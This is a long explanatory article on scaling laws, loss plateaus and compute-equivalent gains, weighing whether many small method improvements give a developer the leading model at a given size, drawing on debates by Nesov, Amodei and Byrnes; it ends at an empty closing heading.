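# Can many small training and architecture improvements produce the leading AI model at a given size?

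## What a loss plateau is and how efficiency gains are measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, given the text so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such models. A developer can improve a model by using a larger network, more text and more computing power, or by finding better methods, such as a change to the network's design, a better training procedure, or cleaner text. Most single improvements in method are small, and AI companies often keep them secret. People in the field disagree about how much combining dozens of them improves a model, and whether it could give a company the best model of a given size even against rivals with more computing power.

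Part of the disagreement comes from confusing similar-sounding quantities. A method can reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given size without improving the best possible model of that size, and the usual unit for measuring progress doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

### Loss, tokens and training compute

Models read text in tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. A model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. Lowering the loss by 0.01 multiplies that probability by about 1.01, raising it from 14.4% to 14.5%.

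Per-token loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers use bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of the text using the model's predictions. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) calculates this by dividing the per-token loss by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token. It describes one tokenizer that averages about 2.4 bytes per token and another that averages about 3.7. With those tokenizers, two models at 1.2 bits per byte would have per-token losses of 2.0 and 3.1, even though they predict the text equally well.

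Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested a model called Chinchilla on many kinds of text. Its loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.026 on Ubuntu chat logs.

The parameter count, N, is the number of adjustable values in the network, and is what people usually mean by a model's size. D is the number of tokens in the training run. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run takes, which is approximately 6ND. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so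 its training run took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The scaling law and its plateau

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It is still the standard form, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and it shrinks as D increases.

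If N stays fixed while D grows without limit, the last term goes to zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. This value is the loss plateau, which a model of this size, built and trained by this method, approaches but never gets below.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), the formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.94 and its plateau at 1.77. But rounding had distorted the published exponents, and the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658).

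| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss reached | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Plateau | 1.77 | 1.90 |

The two fits give nearly the same size term, which is the part of the plateau that a better method might lower. They differ on the floor underneath it and on how far above its plateau Chinchilla's loss was when training stopped. The refit is the better guide because it fits the recovered data more closely and implies a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which the Chinchilla team used. The original constants imply about 70. Both fits still extrapolate to unlimited data, and to models larger than the 16 billion parameters of the largest model behind them.

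The size term limits the room for improvement only if E is a true floor. In that case, no method could lower the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model more than about 0.08 below its plateau, which is the gain from making the model infinitely large. But E is estimated by fitting a curve, and two fits to much the same data gave values 0.12 apart, a difference larger than the 0.08 itself. A better method might also remove some of the loss counted in E. The 0.08 is therefore useful as a sense of scale, but it doesn't prove that there is a limit.

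*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies that will run a model for millions of users prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because each answer then costs less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model would be 0.045 above its plateau using the 2022 constants, or 0.014 above it using the refit.

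A larger model can also have a lower plateau than a smaller one but finish training with a higher loss. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training the two models took roughly the same compute. With the 2022 constants, Gopher's plateau is 1.74 and Chinchilla's is 1.77. But Gopher's training stopped further from its plateau, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.99, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better when the models were measured, beating Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts.

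### Lowering the plateau or getting there sooner

Suppose a developer finds a trick that cuts A by 10%. The model now performs as if it had 0.9^(−1/0.34) ≈ 1.36 times as many parameters. That is a large saving for a company whose cost per use rises with the number of parameters. The loss falls by 10% of 0.083, or about 0.008. Both descriptions are correct, but people often misunderstand each other because some quote the multiplier and others quote the change in loss.

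A different trick might cut B by 10%. By the same arithmetic, this makes each token of training data worth about 1.46 tokens. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, it lowers the loss by 0.016, twice as much as the cut to A. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, it lowers the loss by only about 0.0045, while the cut to A still lowers it by 0.008. With unlimited data, the cut to B doesn't lower the loss at all, because it only helps the model reach the same plateau sooner.

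It is not always obvious whether a new method lowers the plateau or only speeds up the approach to it. Hoffmann and colleagues derive the size term from the best possible transformer (the standard network design) with N parameters. Read strictly, this means only a design change can lower the plateau, because the training procedure affects only the last term. But real training does not find the best possible parameters, and the fitted value of A will include any shortfall that remains after a very long run. A better optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, could therefore do either. The only way to find out is to train for a long time with both the old and new optimizers and compare the losses.

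Fitted curves are too imprecise for that comparison. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E. Kim and colleagues estimated a related limit from three sets of runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the estimates varied by up to 0.02. A gain of 0.008 is smaller than either of these uncertainties. Comparing long runs that use the same data and test text can detect much smaller differences, but these runs are expensive at the model sizes that matter.

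### Three targets

OpenAI's *What is Parameter Golf?*, the guide to a 2026 contest in training very small models, sets out three targets that a researcher might aim at:

- L(N), the lowest loss at a fixed parameter count, with data and compute unlimited. This is the plateau.
- L(D), the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data, with size and compute unlimited.
- L(T), the least training time to reach a fixed loss, which is the aim of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small model quickly.

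OpenAI classifies its contest as an L(N) problem, but that is only roughly right because the rules also cap training at ten minutes and limit size in megabytes rather than parameter count.

A method can do well on one target and poorly on another. The cut to B above helps with L(T) but not with L(N). For L(D), Kim and colleagues limited the training text to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With well-chosen settings, the loss approached 3.43 as they made a single model larger. When they instead averaged the predictions of more and more models, each with 300 million parameters, it approached 3.34, and retuning the settings for averaging lowered that limit to 3.27. The best settings for a large group made each model repeat the data more often and fit it more closely than the best settings for a single model did, so tests on one model at a time would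 have ruled them out.

That is their argument for judging a training recipe by the limit it approaches, and it also applies to the loss plateau at a fixed model size. A comparison after a short run mostly measures which recipe is approaching its limit fastest.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements are reported in units that can't be compared directly, such as a lower loss or three more points on a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training compute as a common unit. Researchers first train a model without the improvement, making the best use of compute C, and measure its performance. They then measure the performance of a model with the same compute and the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it.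 The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one with five times the compute, the gain is 5. People in the industry often call this a "compute multiplier".

The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 5 over the older method has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

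*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into the scaling law. It replaces N with effective parameters and D with effective data, both of which grow over the years as methods improve, and combines them into effective compute through the same 6ND rule. This single number doesn't show whether an improvement lowers the plateau. If the developer chooses the best size and amount of data for each budget, the earlier trick that cuts A by 10% has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.36. The one that cuts B by 10% has a higher gain, 1.46, even though it doesn't lower the plateau. A company with a long list of compute multipliers may therefore need much less compute to train but have no better a model at a given size once everyone trains for long enough, and an outsider can't tell from the list alone whether that is the case.

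The gain can also change as the compute budget grows. On a chart of capability against compute, the simplest improvement shifts the whole curve sideways by the same factor. Other improvements make the curve steeper, so the factor grows with the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old one reaches with C. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent. In the scaling law, for example, raising α from 0.34 to 0.35 has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by 1.84 in a model with one billion parameters, and by 2.08 in one with 70 billion. The paper found a much stronger scale dependence in a real case. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the network design that came before it, at reaching an easy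 loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, measured progress depends heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, which means zero yearly progress by that measure.

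The measured gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues found that training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text was equivalent to using about 5 times the compute when models were tested on general science and engineering questions, and more than 67 times when they were tested on mathematics. Training a model on examples of people following instructions, and on human preferences, was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions but gave no gain on many other language tests. These figures are rough, and most are lower bounds from other people's published results, but the differences between tests are too large for any plausible error to explain.

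### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

Customers want models to give them answers, working code and finished tasks. Developers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems. Loss is still a useful measure because it is precise, takes little compute to measure, and usually moves with benchmark results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that benchmark results for models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve when plotted against bits per byte. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found much the same across very different architectures, provided that the training data was the same.

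Loss and benchmark results can correlate well over a wide range of losses but still rank models differently when their losses are close, as they are when an improvement is small. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared methods that save memory by training a compressed form of the network. Across 90 saved models, it found a high correlation, about 0.87, between perplexity (another form of loss) and benchmark results. Yet on several groups of tasks, the best method was not the one with the lowest perplexity at every size, but one outside the top two by perplexity. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested seven variations on a baseline. All seven lowered the loss and raised average accuracy, but ranking them by loss gave a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Noise explains some of this, since the models were small and benchmarks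 don't distinguish well between models of that size.

Noise explains only part of the mismatch between loss and benchmark scores. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, but loss measures only the probability of the right text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models that had repeated their data so often that their loss on new text was rising, while their benchmark scores kept improving. The right answers were becoming less probable, but the probability of the wrong answers was falling faster.

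Design choices can also lower training loss without improving task performance. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide network of 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one of 256 layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on the tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, and found that the value with the lowest loss did not always give the best model after further training on reasoning problems. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found almost no relation between training loss and the ability to work with very long documents.

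How well loss predicts benchmark results depends on the text used to measure it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fitted a scaling law to documents held back from the training data and used it to choose a batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. As a check, the paper halved that batch size in a run of 2 trillion tokens. Ten benchmarks improved, one got worse and 48 showed no significant change. The paper then ranked a set of models by loss and by benchmark average. The agreement score between the two rankings was 42% when loss was measured on the held-back documents, and between 87% and 94% when it was measured on text chosen for its relevance to the benchmarks.

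Better training data is the hardest improvement to score this way. *LLMs on the Line* found that the relation between loss and benchmark results changes with the training data. Gundlach and colleagues left changes in training data out of their experiments, partly because losses on different datasets are hard to compare. A company that replaces random web pages with worked mathematics problems may greatly improve its model's results on a mathematics test, with little or no improvement in loss on ordinary web text. Estimates of progress that use loss on a fixed text will tend to miss that gain, which estimates that use benchmarks will tend to count.

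## The view that compute decides and no developer has a large secret advantage

In August 2024, DMMF (2024) posted a question titled *things that confuse me about the current AI market* on the internet forum LessWrong. Some 15 companies reportedly had models better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and DMMF had expected the experienced companies to be far ahead. One respondent answered that the current models had no "secret sauce", meaning methods or data that one developer has and others don't. On this view, almost any competent engineering team could build a leading model if it was willing to pay for the compute.

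DMMF was especially puzzled by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had reached third place with what looked like a small team and few resources. Other users replied that xAI had raised $6 billion that May and, by Musk's account, had trained its latest model on 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That fits the respondent's explanation well. But xAI's early team also included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who may have brought methods with them.

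### The argument from Llama 3.1 405B

The respondent's evidence was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released a month earlier with a long technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is a dense transformer, meaning that it uses all of its parameters, 405 billion in this case, for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,000 H100s. The run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

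Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 over a mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible. It also used fairly simple methods in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions. The architecture is close to Llama 2's. One change saves memory when the model runs, and a new tokenizer fits 3.94 characters of English into each token instead of 3.17, so the model trains on more text for the same compute. Meta attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to greater scale.

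To choose the model's size, Meta trained small models with budgets of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and extrapolated. For the full budget, this gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta then built, although the largest experiment had used only 1/3,800 of the final compute. Meta also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It used compute to predict the probability the model would give to the correct answers, then used that probability to predict the score. The forecast was only slightly too low. This is one benchmark, and an easy one for a model of this size, but the result suggests that a company following a conservative recipe can roughly predict how well a model will perform before paying to train it.

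Meta's comparison with the best closed models of the time included these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

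Llama scored above GPT-4 and slightly below GPT-4o on all four tests. The Interconnects article *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy* called its launch the first for an open model where comparisons with closed frontier models seemed fair.

The respondent went further than this evidence allows, writing that Llama had no advances in architecture or training over GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Other users pointed out that Llama had a better attention mechanism and activation function, that Meta had used synthetic data in post-training, and that GPT-3 had seen only about an eighth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size. The respondent agreed that the work on scaling laws had made a big difference. These methods were all public, so the corrections don't contradict the claim about secrets, but they show that "just spend the compute" depends on several years of other people's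 research.

It also assumes a lot of engineering. The respondent called the remaining engineering challenges minor, but Meta wrote its own version of the software that passes data between chips, split the model across them in four ways at once, and dealt with 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

### Nesov's argument from the models nobody had

Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI compute on LessWrong, used Llama in a separate debate about how much methods had improved. Another user had claimed that the improvements published since the transformer were together equivalent to well over 1,000 times more compute. Nesov put the compute-equivalent gain at between 5 and 20 times, excluding better chips, bigger budgets and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data. The lower end rests on a published comparison between the original transformer and a modernised one, and Nesov said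 the upper end was speculation.

If the figure of 1,000 were right, Llama, a modernised transformer that already has a gain of about 5, would still be missing methods worth a further factor of 200. A team that applied all of them could match Llama with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about six weeks on 128 H100s and cost roughly $300,000. Many capable teams without a large company's budget would have wanted to do this, but none had.

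The nearest case was Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. But it was trained with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute in question, and Nesov suspected that much of its success came from post-training, because it didn't seem quite as smart as Llama.

Nesov concluded that even the leading labs lacked the missing methods. Nesov estimated that they could spend about 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model. With a further 200-fold gain from those methods, their effective compute would have been 400 times Llama's, and their models should have been far better than Llama. But the models they had released were close to it. Nesov also concluded that nobody else had such methods, since the labs would have copied anything that effective.

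Nesov's explanation for the many papers that report large savings was that a lot of improvements disappear in larger models or don't combine with one another, and that many researchers can't afford the experiments that would measure the saving properly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a gain that disappeared in a larger model, though it concerns data. Meta ended the training of its 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, which raised scores by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other, but the same step made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Nesov also mentioned the company Mosaic, which had built its strategy around collecting compute multipliers and whose model DBRX Nesov regarded as a failure.

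The other user replied that peak capability matters more than efficiency, and that a better architecture might have let Yi-Lightning gain more from its long training because returns would have diminished more slowly. This claim is about the loss plateau, which Nesov's multiplier doesn't measure. The two largely agreed about secrets, however, as the other user also thought that the leading labs had no more than a factor-of-two advantage over published methods.

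Nesov's argument is very strong against a secret 200-fold advantage, because a lead that large would be hard to miss once a lab spent its full budget on a released model. It is much weaker against a threefold advantage, which a lab might have used to make its models cheaper.

### Hunyuan-Large

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to a similar view after reading about Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Tencent (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 391*). The model has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Tencent had fitted its own scaling laws on small models and added synthetic data to its training text, and Clark saw little mystery in any of this. Hunyuan-Large beat Llama 3.1 405B on several tests of knowledge and mathematics, though Llama scored higher on some harder ones.

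Clark concluded that "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters". Tencent's training run had used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, while many Western frontier models used between 10^25 and 10^26. Clark thought the same team might compete with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had as much compute.

Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that skill had spread widely, but it fits poorly with the idea that compute decides. By Clark's figures, it roughly matched Llama with between a quarter and a fortieth of the compute. The real gap may be smaller. Clark thought the paper looked sensible, but warned that Chinese labs had sometimes inflated their benchmark scores and that there was no substitute for talking to the model. If even part of the gap is real, published methods that Meta chose not to use had the same effect as several times more compute. A developer can therefore be well ahead of a rival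 without any secrets if it uses public methods better.

### How large an advantage parity can hide

Users in *things that confuse me about the current AI market* cited a rumoured 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the original GPT-4, about half of Llama's compute. If the two models were equally good, OpenAI's methods were about twice as efficient as the ones Meta used 16 months later. The thread's estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of that generation, ranged from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. These are higher than Llama's figure, so they don't suggest that Google had an advantage.

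The training compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not public. If Claude took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's advantage over Meta was small. If it took 10^25, the advantage was nearly four times. Both estimates treat Claude and Llama as equally good overall. Claude led on six of the 15 tests for which Meta listed scores for both, and Llama led on eight. Inferring that a model about as good as Llama took about as much compute to train would assume that nobody had better methods.

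There is some reason to think the closed labs did use less compute. Interconnects describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as building mixtures of experts and then distilling them into small, cheap models, while Meta concentrated on scale. Many people in the field think Meta made up for Llama 3.1 405B's poor efficiency with a great deal of compute. The respondent who started the argument also accepted that a simple architecture might need up to three times as much compute.

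Benchmarks are too imprecise to settle the question. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, doubling the compute at Llama's scale lowers the loss by about 0.009, and multiplying it by 200 lowers the loss by about 0.045. These estimates are rough because the constants come from different data and much smaller models. Other influences on a test score can easily hide a difference of 0.009. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama by 2.6 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but Llama won by 0.3 when the prompt had no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

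Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. The respondent thought that organisations claiming to match GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost always exaggerating. From experience, the respondent rated Llama as equal to the original GPT-4 and worse than Claude.

Similar size doesn't guarantee similar performance. In Meta's comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion parameters, scored 62.7% on MMLU-Pro and 41.1% on MATH, while Llama scored 73.3% and 73.8%. A single pair of models can't separate the effects of compute, data and post-training. An MIT study of 809 models later tried to separate them.

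### Would a secret show?

A user in the same discussion objected that major efficiency tricks, if they existed, would probably not be public. If so, the absence of known tricks is weak evidence either way. Shawn Wang told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that outsiders knew less and less about what the big labs were doing, and that even the size of GPT-4 was unknown. He also said these labs were all looking for step changes in architecture.

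The respondent replied that a very large secret would have visible effects outside the lab. Cloud companies host some of these models and decide how much hardware to buy and where to use it, and labs decide where to put their staff. A method that cut costs a hundredfold would visibly change those decisions. This argument works for extreme cases, as the respondent said, but a twofold saving would be very hard to see from outside, because demand was growing quickly and a lab could use the spare chips for something else.

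Even Llama was not fully open, because Meta did not publish the training dataset. A competitor could copy the architecture from Meta's report but would have to rebuild the data. The report did describe how Meta cleaned the text, including its rule for deleting repeated lines and its use of Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages. It also gave the final mix: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The respondent guessed that the improvements in data were minor apart from volume, whereas Meta listed data quality first among the reasons for its gains.

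Another respondent thought that the leading labs had small technical secrets, but that rivals could make up for them with more compute or a different approach. Timing may also make the labs look more equal than they are. Late starters could use research published after GPT-4 was trained, which would help explain why their models slightly surpassed it. Meanwhile, the leaders were putting their newest methods into models that nobody outside the labs had seen.

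All of this concerns the models of 2024. The first respondent warned that the next generation might be different and mentioned OpenAI's project Strawberry, which led to the reasoning model o1. Observers have since made the same inference about reasoning models. They note that the leading labs' versions perform about equally well and conclude that probably no lab has a much better way of scaling them.

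Nesov later extended the compute view from training models to running them. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the largest flagship models at the time, each had several trillion parameters. Serving such models efficiently takes groups of closely linked chips with several terabytes of fast memory in total, and Nesov judged Nvidia's systems to be about a year behind those of Google and Amazon. A company that depended on Nvidia would have to offer a smaller flagship, however good its methods were. On this account, hardware determines which sizes a company can compete at, but not who has the best model at each size. A user in the 2024 thread who mostly agreed with the first respondent allowed that developers might have secret techniques that each lower the loss plateau slightly and might together produce the best model of its size.

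## The view that many small gains add up

The user who made that suggestion in *things that confuse me about the current ai market* wrote that such techniques might or might not exist, and guessed that large companies care more about them than about cheaper training.

The idea that such techniques add up is compatible with much of the compute view, because a rival with more chips could still train a larger and better model. A company also gains an advantage only from techniques its rivals lack, so if it has twenty and they have fifteen of them, only the other five give it an advantage.

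### Why a smaller model can be worth more than cheaper training

A company trains a model once but runs it for every answer it sells. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N FLOP per token and running takes about 2N, the figure that *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has taken as much compute as training it did. For a model like Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens.

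The trick that cuts A in the scaling law by 10% makes a model perform as if it had 1.36 times as many parameters. A company could therefore offer a model with 51 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion and use 27% less compute on every token. The trick that cuts B mostly saves training compute, which the company pays for only once.

When a smaller model takes more compute to train, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) finds the break-even point by dividing the extra training compute by the compute saved on each token. If the 51-billion-parameter model took an extra 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about half the compute used to train Chinchilla, it would break even after about 8 trillion tokens. The company could also use the saved compute to improve quality by letting the model try each question several times. With a fixed amount of compute, the smaller model gets 1.36 attempts for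 each attempt by the larger one.

Running costs are only part of the budget, however. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. This counts against the user's guess, at least for Anthropic, because cheaper training and experiments would reduce a larger part of the budget. But Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so with a model that needed less compute per answer, it could have sold more answers using the same chips.

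### Compute multipliers

The best-known account of small gains from inside a leading company is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He published it in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models at a lower cost. Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company regularly finds many compute multipliers. Small ones of about 1.2x are frequent, some are about 2x, and occasionally a company finds one of about 10x. He guessed that these gains combined to about 4x a year at the time. Eight gains of 1.2x would reach that (1.2^8 = 4.3), and so would two gains of 2x.

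Small gains can produce a large one because they multiply. Twenty gains of 5% improve a model by a factor of 1.05^20 = 2.65, whereas adding them would give only 2. If each gain made a model perform as if it had 5% more parameters, a model with 70 billion parameters would perform like one with 186 billion. With the 2022 constants, its plateau would fall by about 0.023, more than a quarter of the size term, which would be a substantial lead over another 70-billion-parameter model. But each technique would lower the loss by only 0.001 or slightly more, which is very hard to measure. The arithmetic also assumes that the gains don't overlap or shrink in larger models. If the true average gain were 3%, the combined factor would be 1.8.

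Amodei's multipliers also differ from the techniques in the 2024 claim. He counts both improvements to the architecture and ways of running the same model more efficiently on the hardware. A program that does the same calculations in half the time gives the company a factor of 2, but it does not change where the loss plateaus.

He does argue that gains in training carry over to running costs. His example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Customers got far more for their money, but price also depends on profit margins and chip costs, so the example doesn't show how much better models of a fixed size became.

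In the essay, Amodei treats fast progress as a reason not to be impressed by DeepSeek. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, a newcomer should be able to match a model from about a year earlier for a quarter to a third of the cost. He judged DeepSeek's model to be worse than the American ones by a further factor of about 2, so a cost 8 times lower would have been normal. He expected American companies to achieve the same savings soon, without copying DeepSeek, because they were on the same trend. On this account, the gains are large, but a company could find dozens of improvements in a year and be no further ahead, because competitors find similar ones at about the same time.

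Amodei nevertheless thinks some of these methods are worth stealing. At an event in March 2025, he warned of industrial espionage and said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He had an interest in saying so, because he was asking for government help, but he also knows what Anthropic keeps secret.

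### The objection that the multipliers count hardware twice

Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that core training methods have improved far less than Amodei's figures suggest. He warned that he had written the article quickly and had no experience training language models. He revised it heavily in February 2026 after others criticised the first version.

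Byrnes accepts that the switch from LSTMs to the transformer was very important, as was Chinchilla's correction of an earlier scaling rule, which had led developers to build models too large for their training data. He estimates that other improvements to the core learning method, such as the architecture, the optimizer and the tokenizer, have together raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

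Byrnes multiplies rough guesses to reach an estimate of about 9. Mixture of experts contributes a factor of 2, or perhaps 3 with DeepSeek's refinements. Five smaller changes together contribute less than 1.5, according to ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for tricks those experiments left out. His first version put the total at 3 to 5. The new figure falls within Nesov's range of 5 to 20, and both estimates leave out Chinchilla's correction.

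Byrnes doesn't think progress has been slow overall. He puts better data and methods for working with long documents in a separate category, and considers both important. He also separates out changes such as training models to reason at length, which let models do new things and are hard to express as a saving in compute.

Byrnes disagrees with Amodei about the total gain. A fourfold improvement every year for seven years would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. Byrnes reads Amodei's essay as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold, since three of the rare tenfold gains alone would give 1,000. He can't find a gain close to that size among the known changes to the learning method. Anson Ho had a similar problem with his own estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that software becomes 10 times as efficient each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3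 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He found this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

Byrnes's explanation is that many of Amodei's multipliers are probably optimisations for particular hardware, and that some of these count the same gain twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work at 60% of their maximum speed. The company doubles its number of chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software to bring utilisation back to 60%, and they might reasonably record a multiplier of 1.5. But the company now has twice the chips at the original utilisation, so its useful compute has only doubled. Multiplying the growth in chips by the engineers' 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase.

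New chips can cause the same error. If a chip can calculate faster with less precise numbers, engineers have to change the training method so that the model still trains properly. The saving might then be counted twice, once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm.

Optimisations also have a ceiling, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes thinks they might make a careless early program 20 times faster, and still make a better one 3 times faster several months later. But he doesn't believe they can keep multiplying speed by the same factor every two years.

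Amodei's words are consistent with this reading. In the essay, he compares his guess with an estimate of 1.68 times a year that his team published in 2020, and notes that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware. This suggests that his guess of 4 times a year includes at least some of both. Yet two months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he attributed the fourfold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms.

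The size of an undisclosed advantage depends heavily on which rate is right. If methods become four times as efficient each year, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has a twofold advantage in effective compute. At 30% a year, the same lead gives only a 14% advantage. Byrnes was more interested in an older dispute. Some people think that those who work on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the most efficient method that their data and hardware allow. Others expect a very large collection of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together make an enormous difference. Byrnes favours the first view and thinks the history of language models weakly supports it.

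### Replies to the objection

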